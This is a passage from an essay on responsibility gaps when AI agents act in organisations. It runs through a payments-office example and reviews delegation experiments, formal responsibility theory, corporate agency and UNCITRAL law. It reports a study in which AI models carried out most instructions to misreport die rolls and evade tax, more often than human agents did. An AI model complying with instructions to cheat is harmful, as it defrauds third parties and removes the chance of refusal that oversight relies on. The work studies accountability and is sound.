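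*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a group can make its members less responsible, for instance by creating an atmosphere of lawlessness, without being responsible itself, because no fixed quantity of responsibility has to be preserved. An agent might likewise make the approver less blameworthy without making anyone more so, in which case there would be no share of the blame to reassign. Shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to one. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two independent assassins who each fire a fatal shot at a mayor and are each fully responsible for the death.

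If this is right, there is no agent's share of responsibility to assign, and each person in the office is responsible only for their own conduct. But the same article cites evidence that people often treat responsibility as roughly zero-sum, and blame one party less once they have identified another. An agent could then draw blame away from people who deserve it.

### Does delegation shift blame?

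In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested how far people can shift blame by delegating. Students in Zurich played for money in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave the first and second players 9 each and the other two, the receivers, 1 each. The first player could choose a split or pass the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. One receiver could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the others. In a variant, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split.

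| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from first player | Average points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player chose it after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it (die variant) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die chose it after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the first player's punishment by about 70 per cent, and delegating to a die by about 36 per cent. Punishment of the first player was hardly higher in another variant, where delegation was the only way to get the unfair split. First players seem to have understood that delegating reduced their punishment, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish and 17 per cent did when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds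 to 66 per cent in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. Let *p* be the probability of the unfair split that observers expect at the start, and *q* the probability they expect once the first player has delegated. If delegation raised the probability and the second player then chose the unfair split, the first player's share of responsibility is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) and the second player's is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The players' choices in the main version give *p* ≈ 0.39 and *q* = 0.40, so an observer who guessed these values correctly would assign the first player only about 2 per cent of the responsibility. The receivers were harsher on the first player, who received about a quarter of the punishment. Even so, the measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions.

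Under this measure, chance carries no responsibility, so a first player who raises the risk of an unfair result by delegating to a die is fully responsible if that result occurs. Whether an AI agent shields its user from blame may therefore depend on whether onlookers see it as more like a second player or a die.

In Carro and Lagnado's (2026) *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated the blame due to the system and to its user from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, they gave the AI 73.7 and the user 49.7. The ratings changed little when the AI had also chosen the goal. Like the user who asked only for money, the caseworker specified a result,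 a cleared backlog, and left the method to the agent. People would probably treat the refunds agent more like another person who shares the blame than like a random device.

Two further results from Carro and Lagnado complicate this. When they swapped the roles of human and AI, participants saw the human as the greater cause even where both did the same thing, so people do not simply prefer to blame machines. And when the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause but the AI as no more or less of one. That fits the claim that involving more parties reduces the blame on some of them. However, the participants were rating short stories, and blaming a machine had no consequences for them.

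Courts cannot leave part of the fault with an AI system, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI agent deletes business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks for both of their cases, 36 per cent at first put some fault on the AI.

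Three participants began with the same division of fault: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One of them later gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their original shares, which gave the victim 12 per cent, the deployer 47 and the user 41. The third cut the deployer's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

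Nguyen and colleagues count 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI as "leaking" fault to the victim or the user. That figure uses a baseline in which the deployer absorbs all the reassigned fault, which is open to dispute. Against a baseline that divides the fault proportionally, 27 per cent leaked. No group divided the fault twice without the new instruction, so some of this may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, it suggests that no longer blaming the agent does not reliably shift the blame to the company behind it. In the payments office, some of the blame might fall on the caseworker.

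### Do people behave worse when they delegate?

Others may blame people less without those people feeling less responsible. But Bartling and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation led to more unfair outcomes, apparently because delegators felt less responsible and delegates felt bound by orders.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegation to machines. In the first, 597 participants reported ten private die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. About 75 per cent of these participants asked for honest reports when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll, compared with about 50 per cent when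 they chose example data to train the machine and about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

Like the caseworker's request, the dial lets a person ask for a result without spelling out the shortcut that will produce it. "Clear the backlog" might be easier to say than "skip the checks". Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating morally easier, but their evidence is how people behaved. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. So the experiments are better evidence that delegation can weaken restraint than they are of what people feel.

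Other factors may matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. In a version about tax, where evasion took money from the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than human agents (85.0 per cent).

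The agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Even so, an organisation that replaces people in a chain with software can lose the chance that one of them will refuse.

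A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to make up for this. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting in that particular task, added to the end of the user's instructions. For the payments office, the equivalent would be a ban on changing a supplier's bank details without a phone call, which somebody would have had to think of before the forged email arrived.

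## Who could have prevented the harm

Thompson judged officials by what they caused, what they knew and how free they were to act differently. Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to define one part of that judgement, whether a given party could have prevented the harm, precisely enough to calculate it. Their definitions can show when a series of decisions leaves nobody responsible, and whose decision caused that.

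### A test of prevention

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, start from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Under their strict interpretation, a party is *counterfactually responsible* for a harm if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

The paper illustrates the definition with two factories on a river, where 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish. If factory A dumps 20 kg and factory B dumps 10 kg, only A is responsible, because the fish would have lived if A had held back. If each dumps 10 kg, either could have saved the fish alone, so both are responsible, which is called diffusion of responsibility. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, neither could have guaranteed that the fish would live, so nobody is responsible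 and there is a responsibility gap.

A fixed order of decisions can shrink the gap. If B decides second and knows that A held back, B can save the fish and is responsible if it does not. But if A has already dumped its 20 kg, the gap remains.

For *n* parties that each act once, in a fixed order, the test is short enough to write down. Let H mean that the harm occurs, and let *aᵢ* be the action of party *i*. Then party *i* is responsible if

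Rᵢ = H ∧ ∃*aᵢ* ∀*aᵢ₊₁* … ∀*aₙ* ¬H

Rᵢ is true when the harm occurred and party *i*, given what the earlier parties actually did, could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever actions followed. The gap, G, consists of all the cases in which the harm occurred (H) and no Rᵢ is true.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a clemency case to show that a responsibility gap can remain even when people decide in sequence. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the state's clemency board and governor both agree. Suppose both refuse, and DNA later proves the prisoner innocent. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's life, since the other might have refused. This is still true when the board decides first, as it does in practice, because the board could not have been sure of the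 governor's support and the governor could not overrule the board's refusal.

It seems odd to excuse both of them, since each refusal was enough to make the execution certain. Philosophers have a separate notion for this, responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) showed that even the two notions together leave a gap, in that nobody is responsible for some harms, but the gap closes once we also count responsibility for the gap itself.

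### Responsibility for the gap

Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair had assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that fact. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Formally, it is the same test with the gap in place of the harm:

R²ᵢ = G ∧ ∃*aᵢ* ∀*aᵢ₊₁* … ∀*aₙ* ¬G

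The clemency board is second-order responsible for the prisoner's death when it refuses to support the petition. If it had supported the petition, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible.

If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, there may be no second-order responsibility either, and one can ask who is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once in turn, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, then someone is responsible at order *n* or lower, so the series of questions must end.

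The proof starts from a combination of actions that avoids the harm and works backwards from the last party. If all the others have followed the combination, the last party can prevent the harm, and is first-order responsible if it does not. By following the combination too, the second-to-last party can therefore ensure that someone is responsible for any harm that occurs. If it departs from the combination and harm occurs for which no one is first-order responsible, it is second-order responsible. Repeating this step leads back to the first party, whose responsibility is of order *n* at most.

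The theorem guarantees that someone meets the definition, but not that this person deserves blame. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm, which is quite different from what people ordinarily mean by fault.

### Three decisions about one account

A simplified version of the payments office has three decisions, each made with knowledge of the earlier ones:

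1. The engineer gives the two agents one shared account (*k* = 1) or separate accounts (*k* = 0).
2. The invoices team releases its agent unchecked (*t₁* = 1) or checks it first (*t₁* = 0).
3. The refunds team releases its agent unchecked (*t₂* = 1) or checks it first (*t₂* = 0).

In this version, the refunds agent needs the power to change bank details and make payments. The invoices agent does not need this power and has it only if the account is shared. Assume that an unchecked agent with this power will eventually pay a forger. Harm then occurs if *t₂* = 1, or if both *k* = 1 and *t₁* = 1.

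| Account | Invoices agent | Refunds agent | First-order responsible | Second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Unchecked | Either | Nobody | Engineer and invoices team |
| Shared | Checked | Unchecked | Refunds team | Nobody |
| Separate | Either | Unchecked | Refunds team | Nobody |

All other combinations are harmless. The engineer is never first-order responsible, because the refunds team can cause harm even with separate accounts. The same is true of the invoices team. The refunds team decides last and can usually prevent the harm, but it cannot do so if the account is shared and the invoices agent is already running unchecked.

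In that case nobody is first-order responsible, but two parties are responsible for the gap. The engineer could have prevented it by creating separate accounts, and the invoices team could have prevented it by checking its agent. Either step would have left only the refunds team able to cause harm, and that team would have been responsible. Jiang and Naumov favour higher-order responsibility partly because only one party has it in one of their factory examples. Here two parties have it, so the engineer and the invoices team can still blame each other.

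The main alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. When the account is shared and the invoices agent is unchecked, there are two such groups: the refunds team with the engineer, and the refunds team with the invoices team. The refunds team belongs to both, even if it checked its own agent carefully.

An office could also close the gap by having one person or team make more of the decisions. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) show in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that this works in some cases but not others. If one team ran both agents, it could always prevent the harm by checking both, and would be responsible whenever it did not. But if one manager controlled the account and the invoices agent, the gap would remain, because the manager could not stop the refunds team from releasing an unchecked agent.

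### Adding an approver

Now suppose a final approver can block any payment. The approver could have prevented every harm and is therefore responsible for all of them, so the responsibility gap disappears.

Second-order responsibility exists only where nobody is first-order responsible. So once the approver is in place, the engineer and the invoices team are, strangely, no longer responsible at any order, although they act exactly as before. When the account is shared and the invoices agent is unchecked, only the approver is responsible.

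That seems unfair if the approver had no way to spot the forgery. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give a similar example. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot tell them apart. One straw would give Bob the result he wants, so in a sense he has a winning strategy, but it is hard to blame him for not following it. Naumov and Tao therefore also require that the responsible party know which strategy would work.

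Whether this excuses the approver depends on what counts as harm. If the only harm is a payment to a forger, the approver knows a strategy that always works, which is to block every payment, but then no supplier gets paid. If failing to pay a genuine supplier is also a harm, the approver has to find the one forged change among 140 items. An approver who has only a list of account numbers is in Bob's position. If the approver also has the suppliers' phone numbers and enough time to call them, there is a strategy again, and the approver is responsible for not using it. The power to block payments therefore closes the gap in practice only if the approver can also find out which ones to block.

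Mohsen and Naumov would go further and make at least two parties responsible for every harm, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. They call this peer oversight and recommend it for systems of AI agents, where it protects against a single agent that errs or goes rogue. The payments office would have peer oversight if one team ran both agents and a separate approver reviewed payments, since either the team or the approver could prevent every payment to a forger. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever peer oversight is possible, two parties are enough to provide it.

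Yet peer oversight counts as diffusion under Jiang and Naumov's definition, and they consider diffusion undesirable because it can lead to a "circle of blame". The two assessments are compatible because overlap gives an office a second chance to stop a bad payment, but also lets each party blame someone else afterwards.

### Voids, fragments and dictators

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use a less demanding test. People are responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, their conduct was a cause of it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. An act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The opportunity to do otherwise requires only an option that would have made the person less likely to be a cause, even if they could not have guaranteed a different outcome.

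Even on this test, nobody may be responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void. Voids can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief, as might happen if each team in the payments office had good reason to think the other had secured svc-pay.

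Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

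Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. They prefer fragmentation to a void or a dictator, though they admit that fragmentation makes responsibility harder to judge. In the payments office, the engineer might be responsible for the log not identifying the agent, and the approver for the payment going through. Comparing their shares would mean deciding which of these matters more, and both would have an interest in disputing the answer.

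Naumov and Tao apply the stricter test to yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has already happened. They show that a procedure for making such decisions has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, there is a point at which one party can settle the matter either way. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they prove that when parties act one after another, avoiding diffusion also requires an elected dictatorship.

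The rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles can leave nobody responsible for the outcome. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the president orders a launch and the officers do not carry it out, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch. This gap in responsibility may be worth accepting to make an accidental launch harder. An office that cares only about wrongful payments can similarly let its approver block payments but not make them.

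### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, whereas the discussion so far has treated a party as either responsible or not. The degree is 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's act determined whether the harm occurred. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

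If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of 1.

In the three-decision example without an approver, suppose the account is shared and the refunds team has checked its agent but the invoices team has not. The engineer and the invoices team each have a degree of responsibility of 1, since either could have prevented the harm by choosing differently. If the refunds team has not checked its agent either, one other choice must change before anyone's own choice is decisive, so all three have a degree of 1/2, and the engineer's responsibility has halved because of another team's failure.

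If several agents would each have made the same harmful payment, stopping any one of them achieves almost nothing, while stopping them all prevents the harm. The people responsible for each agent can then use the others as an excuse. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures of AI agents, addresses this problem by comparing how much stopping each agent separately would have reduced the chance of harm with how much stopping all of them would have reduced it. A large difference is a sign that the arrangement produced the harm and that no single agent was decisive.

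*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. In its basic form, one adds the parties' acts in every possible sequence and counts how often each act is the one that makes the harm occur. When all three parties in the example choose badly, the refunds team's act does so in four of the six sequences, and the engineer's and the invoices team's acts in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three the same degree of responsibility, and by Jiang and Naumov's test the refunds team is not responsible at any order. The disagreement is about what to measure, so a better log would not resolve it.

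Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, "degree of blame". It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

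An approver who had never heard of forged invoices would have a degree of blame of 0. A court might instead ask what the approver *should* have known. Chockler and Halpern allow for this, giving the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning its well-documented side effects. The formula works with either what the approver knew or what the approver should have known, but someone has to choose which to use first.

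### Problems with the test

Guaranteed prevention is a demanding standard. In Braham and van Hees's version of the two assassins, two snipers each fire a fatal shot at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim, so neither is responsible under this standard. Braham and van Hees hold both responsible, since each could have avoided being a cause of the death. When all three parties choose badly, the refunds team is also not responsible under the standard, even though its own agent may have sent the money, because the invoices agent would have done harm anyway. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 article is the usual source for the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, and he constructed cases in which that principle fails.

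The test can also assign blame too readily. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, but the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, so by Jiang and Naumov's test he alone was responsible. Most people would want to know why the lorry was so close behind him, but the model leaves out the lorry driver's earlier decisions. Whoever chooses which decisions to include also determines who can be found responsible. If the list for the payments office starts with the engineer, the test cannot find the head of the office responsible.

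The uncle's case also shows that the test ignores duties, such as a driver's duty to brake at a yellow light and keep a safe distance. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the source of failures in groups of AI agents, accounts for them. If one agent makes an error and a second agent fails in its job of catching it, the failure counts as the second agent's, because the system could still have recovered until then. By this rule, the approver would be at fault if verifying bank details was part of the approver's job. If it was nobody's job, the fault would lie earlier in the chain, perhaps with the vendor's sub-agent. Only the office can say whether the approver had that job, and it may never have decided.

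Taking foresight into account creates a different difficulty. *The Accountability Horizon* sets four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals. Only those who helped cause the outcome may bear responsibility, nobody may bear more than they could foresee, at least one party must bear a significant share, and the shares must cover the whole outcome. The paper proves that, within its model, no division can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and humans and agents influence each other in a loop. But people who think some harms are partly bad luck can drop the last condition, and then the proof no longer applies.

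Finally, the calculations quickly become difficult as decisions are added. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight possible combinations, but forty have more than a trillion. A compact formula can describe a large system without listing them all, but checking it for gaps is still hard. For every harmful combination, the checker must find some party with an action that works against every later combination. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for a class called Π₃, where the 3 is the length of the sequence "every", "some", "every". Checking for second-order gaps raises the number to 5. A fast general method for either would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mohsen and Naumov have a fast method for deciding whether some reassignment of control would provide peer oversight, but it needs a complete map of the possible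 decisions, which may be enormous. For AI agents that choose their own steps and sub-agents, it may be impossible to produce that map in advance.

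## When the organisation itself answers

Even if everyone in the payments office has a good excuse, the office may have failed as a whole. Some philosophers therefore hold that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, in addition to its members. This matters for shared accounts because svc-pay belongs to the office and not to anyone in it. Courts also have practical reasons to look to the organisation, since deciding who bears a loss often requires knowing whose act caused it but not which employee or program performed it.

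### A decision that no member made

The philosopher Peter French made the best-known case for corporate responsibility in the late 1970s and 1980s. He argues that a party is responsible for an act only if it acted intentionally, for reasons of its own. A corporation can do this because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of positions showing who decides what, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's. In French's example, three executives of Gulf Oil decide whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes, but if they hold the positions that decide such matters, and joining fits established company policy, then Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for reasons of its own.

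The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a phrase like "Gulf Oil's reasons" is more than shorthand for the reasons of the people who run the company, because a group can decide something that every member opposes. In his example, three employees of a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electric shocks. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

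| | Is the danger serious? | Would the protection work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In a direct vote, all three employees reject the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each of the conditions that would justify it, so the group's views are inconsistent, and it could not defend its decision to anyone who had read the minutes. The employees can avoid this by voting only on the conditions and accepting whatever follows, but then the group gives up the pay rise even though all three members think it should not.

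If the sacrifice turns out to be a mistake, each employee can truthfully say that they thought so all along. They might be to blame for choosing a bad procedure, but a better one is hard to find. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites mathematical results showing that when questions are logically connected, a group usually cannot stay consistent if it settles each question solely by its members' views on that question.

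Even without holding a vote, an organisation can do something that none of its members decided on. Nobody in the payments office judged that €48,000 should go to the forger's account, yet the office sent it there.

### When an organisation is fit to be held responsible

Animals pursue goals too, so acting for reasons is not enough to make a party responsible. According to Pettit, the party must also face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. List adapts these three conditions as moral agency, knowledge and control, and thinks a well-organised company can meet them, for instance by acting on the judgements of an ethics committee.

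Pettit applies the conditions to the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the legal proceedings did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. Pettit would have held the company itself responsible. List cautions that a hurricane may also do terrible damage for which no human is responsible, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. A gap in responsibility is a reason to look for another responsible party, and the conditions determine whether there is one.

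The payments office probably meets List's conditions. It can judge that paying suppliers without checking is wrong, and it can stop payments. The knowledge condition is harder to show, because only the vendor's sub-agent had read the forged email. But List requires only reasonable access to the relevant information, and the office could have required the vendor to pass the email on.

### Organisations compared with AI systems

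List argues that organisations and AI systems raise the same moral problem, since both are agents that are not individual humans. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them. Economists explain firms in these terms, as engineers do robots. List thinks that if science cannot explain a thing's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing it is one. An organisation could count as a kind of AI system, with people in place of electronics.

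List acknowledges that the comparison has a limit. An organisation's acts are made up of its members' acts, so it cannot act unless some of them do. People build an AI system and switch it on, but after that it may need little or no human input. List compares its designers to the parents of an adult, who helped to make the person but are not normally responsible for what the person does.

List treats whether an AI system meets the three conditions as an empirical question, and in 2021 did not claim that any existing system met them. Today's models can discuss moral reasons fluently, but that alone does not prove that those reasons guide what they do. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. Insurance or other assets might have to back that responsibility,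 so that nobody can escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it". For systems that cannot be made responsible agents, List also suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if they were not at fault.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability plausibly fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. The second objection is strong where blame is concerned. The city could agree to pay for everything the refunds agent does, and the supplier would get its money, but the agreement would not make the city deserve blame for a harm it took every reasonable step to prevent.

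### Is svc-pay the office?

If svc-pay is the office's identity, anything done through it looks like the office's act, whoever typed the command. This view is natural from outside the office. Supplier 3317 deals with the city and has no reason to care which team's program was using the account.

French's theory supports this view only in part. Under it, an act is the office's if it came about through the office's decision structure and fitted its policy. The payment seems to qualify, because accepting batches was the approver's job, even though the office did not mean to pay a forger. The change of bank details is more doubtful, because the account had permission to make it but perhaps nobody had decided that an agent should.

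If an intruder had made the same change with a copied key, the log line would be identical, but the change would be an act against the office rather than its own. The office might still be responsible for a different failing, guarding the key badly.

Sharing the account also makes it harder for the office to explain itself. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons and it can respond. The head of the payments office can admit that "we" changed the bank details, but with only svc-pay in the log, the head may be unable to say why. In that case, the supplier could complain to the organisation but would not get an explanation.

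### Whether individuals escape

People may use the organisation's responsibility to avoid their own. Thompson objected to holding only the organisation responsible, and List agrees that its responsibility should not replace that of its members. According to List, a person can be responsible for what a group does by carrying out the act knowingly, willingly and without coercion, as a manager might, by authorising it, as a director or owner does, or by designing the organisation. The same three roles apply to people around an AI system.

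In the payments office, the approver carried out part of the act, though perhaps without knowing about the change of bank. The head authorised the way the teams work. The engineer who issued one account for three programs helped design the system. Blaming the office excuses none of them. The office bears only the blame that remains if their individual failings seem too small for the harm.

A harder problem is that an organisation cannot suffer a penalty by itself. If a court fined the city, the money would come from taxpayers or from the services they use. If particular people deserve to bear that burden, the court could punish them directly, and if nobody does, the fine falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Defenders of corporate punishment often reply that a company's shareholders accept the risk of fines in return for its profits. But that is a better argument for making shareholders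 pay compensation than for punishing them, and it doesn't apply to a city's residents, who have no shares they could sell to avoid the risk.

List and Pettit also give a forward-looking reason, which they call developmental. Parents sometimes treat a teenager as responsible to help the teenager become responsible, and treating a group as responsible may likewise lead its members to organise it better. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* denies that corporate moral responsibility has any such use, arguing that every desirable result can be achieved without it. It also calls the idea incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society.

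The payments office example partly supports this criticism. The city can owe the supplier money under its contract, and the council can order separate accounts, without anyone deciding whether a city can be blameworthy. But the council may reasonably want to say the office did wrong even if each person in it behaved acceptably. Criticising the office costs residents nothing, so the objection to fines does not apply.

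### Whether a loose set of teams is an agent

The city can be responsible as a group, even though the two teams may seem too loosely connected to form an agent. French distinguishes an aggregate, a loose collection of people, from a conglomerate, which has procedures for making decisions and admitting members. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, an aggregate's members are individually responsible for what it does, whereas a conglomerate can be responsible as a group. A conglomerate also continues to exist when its members change, so the city can still be responsible for svc-pay after the engineer who issued it has left.

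The payments office is a conglomerate because it has a head, defined teams and a procedure for approving payments. The users of svc-pay don't form a conglomerate just by sharing a key, since that gives them no way to make decisions together. If any group is responsible, it is therefore the office rather than the users of svc-pay.

Some philosophers hold even unorganised groups responsible. Virginia Held imagines three passers-by who find a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding from the leg. They cannot agree on what to do first, and they do nothing. Held concludes that the three are responsible as a group for failing to organise themselves. The encyclopedia article finds this puzzling, since one sensible person could have taken charge, and it would judge each passer-by separately. It is also more useful to judge the two teams separately. If neither asked who was looking after the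 account, the office can ask each team why.

A more radical doubt is whether groups are agents at all. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with that of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, and asks whether groups exist or whether individuals merely synchronise their intentions. List's argument from explanation answers this doubt only provisionally, because a better explanation in terms of individuals would undermine it. The city's debt doesn't depend on the outcome, because the law can treat a city as a person even if it isn't an agent in the philosophical sense.

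List considers the suggestion that an organisation can respond to reasons only because its human members can, and replies that other mechanisms might give it the same ability. If the suggestion is right, an organisation that replaces most of its staff with AI agents could gradually lose the ability that made it fit to be held responsible. Philosophers have begun to discuss groups made up of humans and AI. David Storrs-Fox's talk at the University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* was titled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

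### A chain across several organisations

The city, the vendor and the model's developer are only an aggregate under French's test, since they have no shared procedure for making decisions. They do not form a fourth agent under List's test either, because describing what each of them did is enough to explain what happened. Accepting that organisations can be responsible therefore does not give us a single party to answer for the whole chain.

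It does simplify the chain, by reducing dozens of people to three organisations that own assets and can sign contracts. They can agree in advance which of them will answer to outsiders and how they will divide the cost. Without such an agreement, the supplier would probably make its claim against the city, the only one of the three it deals with, and the city would have to pursue the vendor.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is part of an effort to make such agreements easier. The institute and UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, are drafting standard terms for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts. Two firms could put the terms in a framework contract, and an online marketplace could include them in its rules. The institute says contracts are a quicker solution than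 legislation, which must compete with other priorities. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so the city and its vendor could not use one to take away the supplier's claim.

### Whose act it is in law

UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, a template that has no force until a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated act belongs to. If they have not agreed on one, the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

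In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Facts that may help identify the user include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. The user need not have known about each step. The city would probably count as the user of the refunds agent, and perhaps also of the sub-agent, even though the vendor operates it. The model law does not affect any claim the city has against the vendor.

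UNCITRAL calls this "attribution", in a narrower sense than in computer security. Article 7 links an act to a person rather than to the machine. It does not establish who sent a particular message, which the guide treats as a separate matter of authentication. If both agents and the nightly script belong to the city, the result under article 7 is the same whichever of them changed the bank details. Applying the article would not show whether an intruder had changed them instead.

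Article 7 also does not decide who is liable. Once an act is attributed to the city, other law determines the consequences, such as whether the city can escape a contract made by mistake. Suppose the refunds agent promised supplier 3317 ten times the agreed price. Under an optional article, the supplier could not rely on that promise if the city could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the city did not expect it. Under another article, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone for breaking the law.

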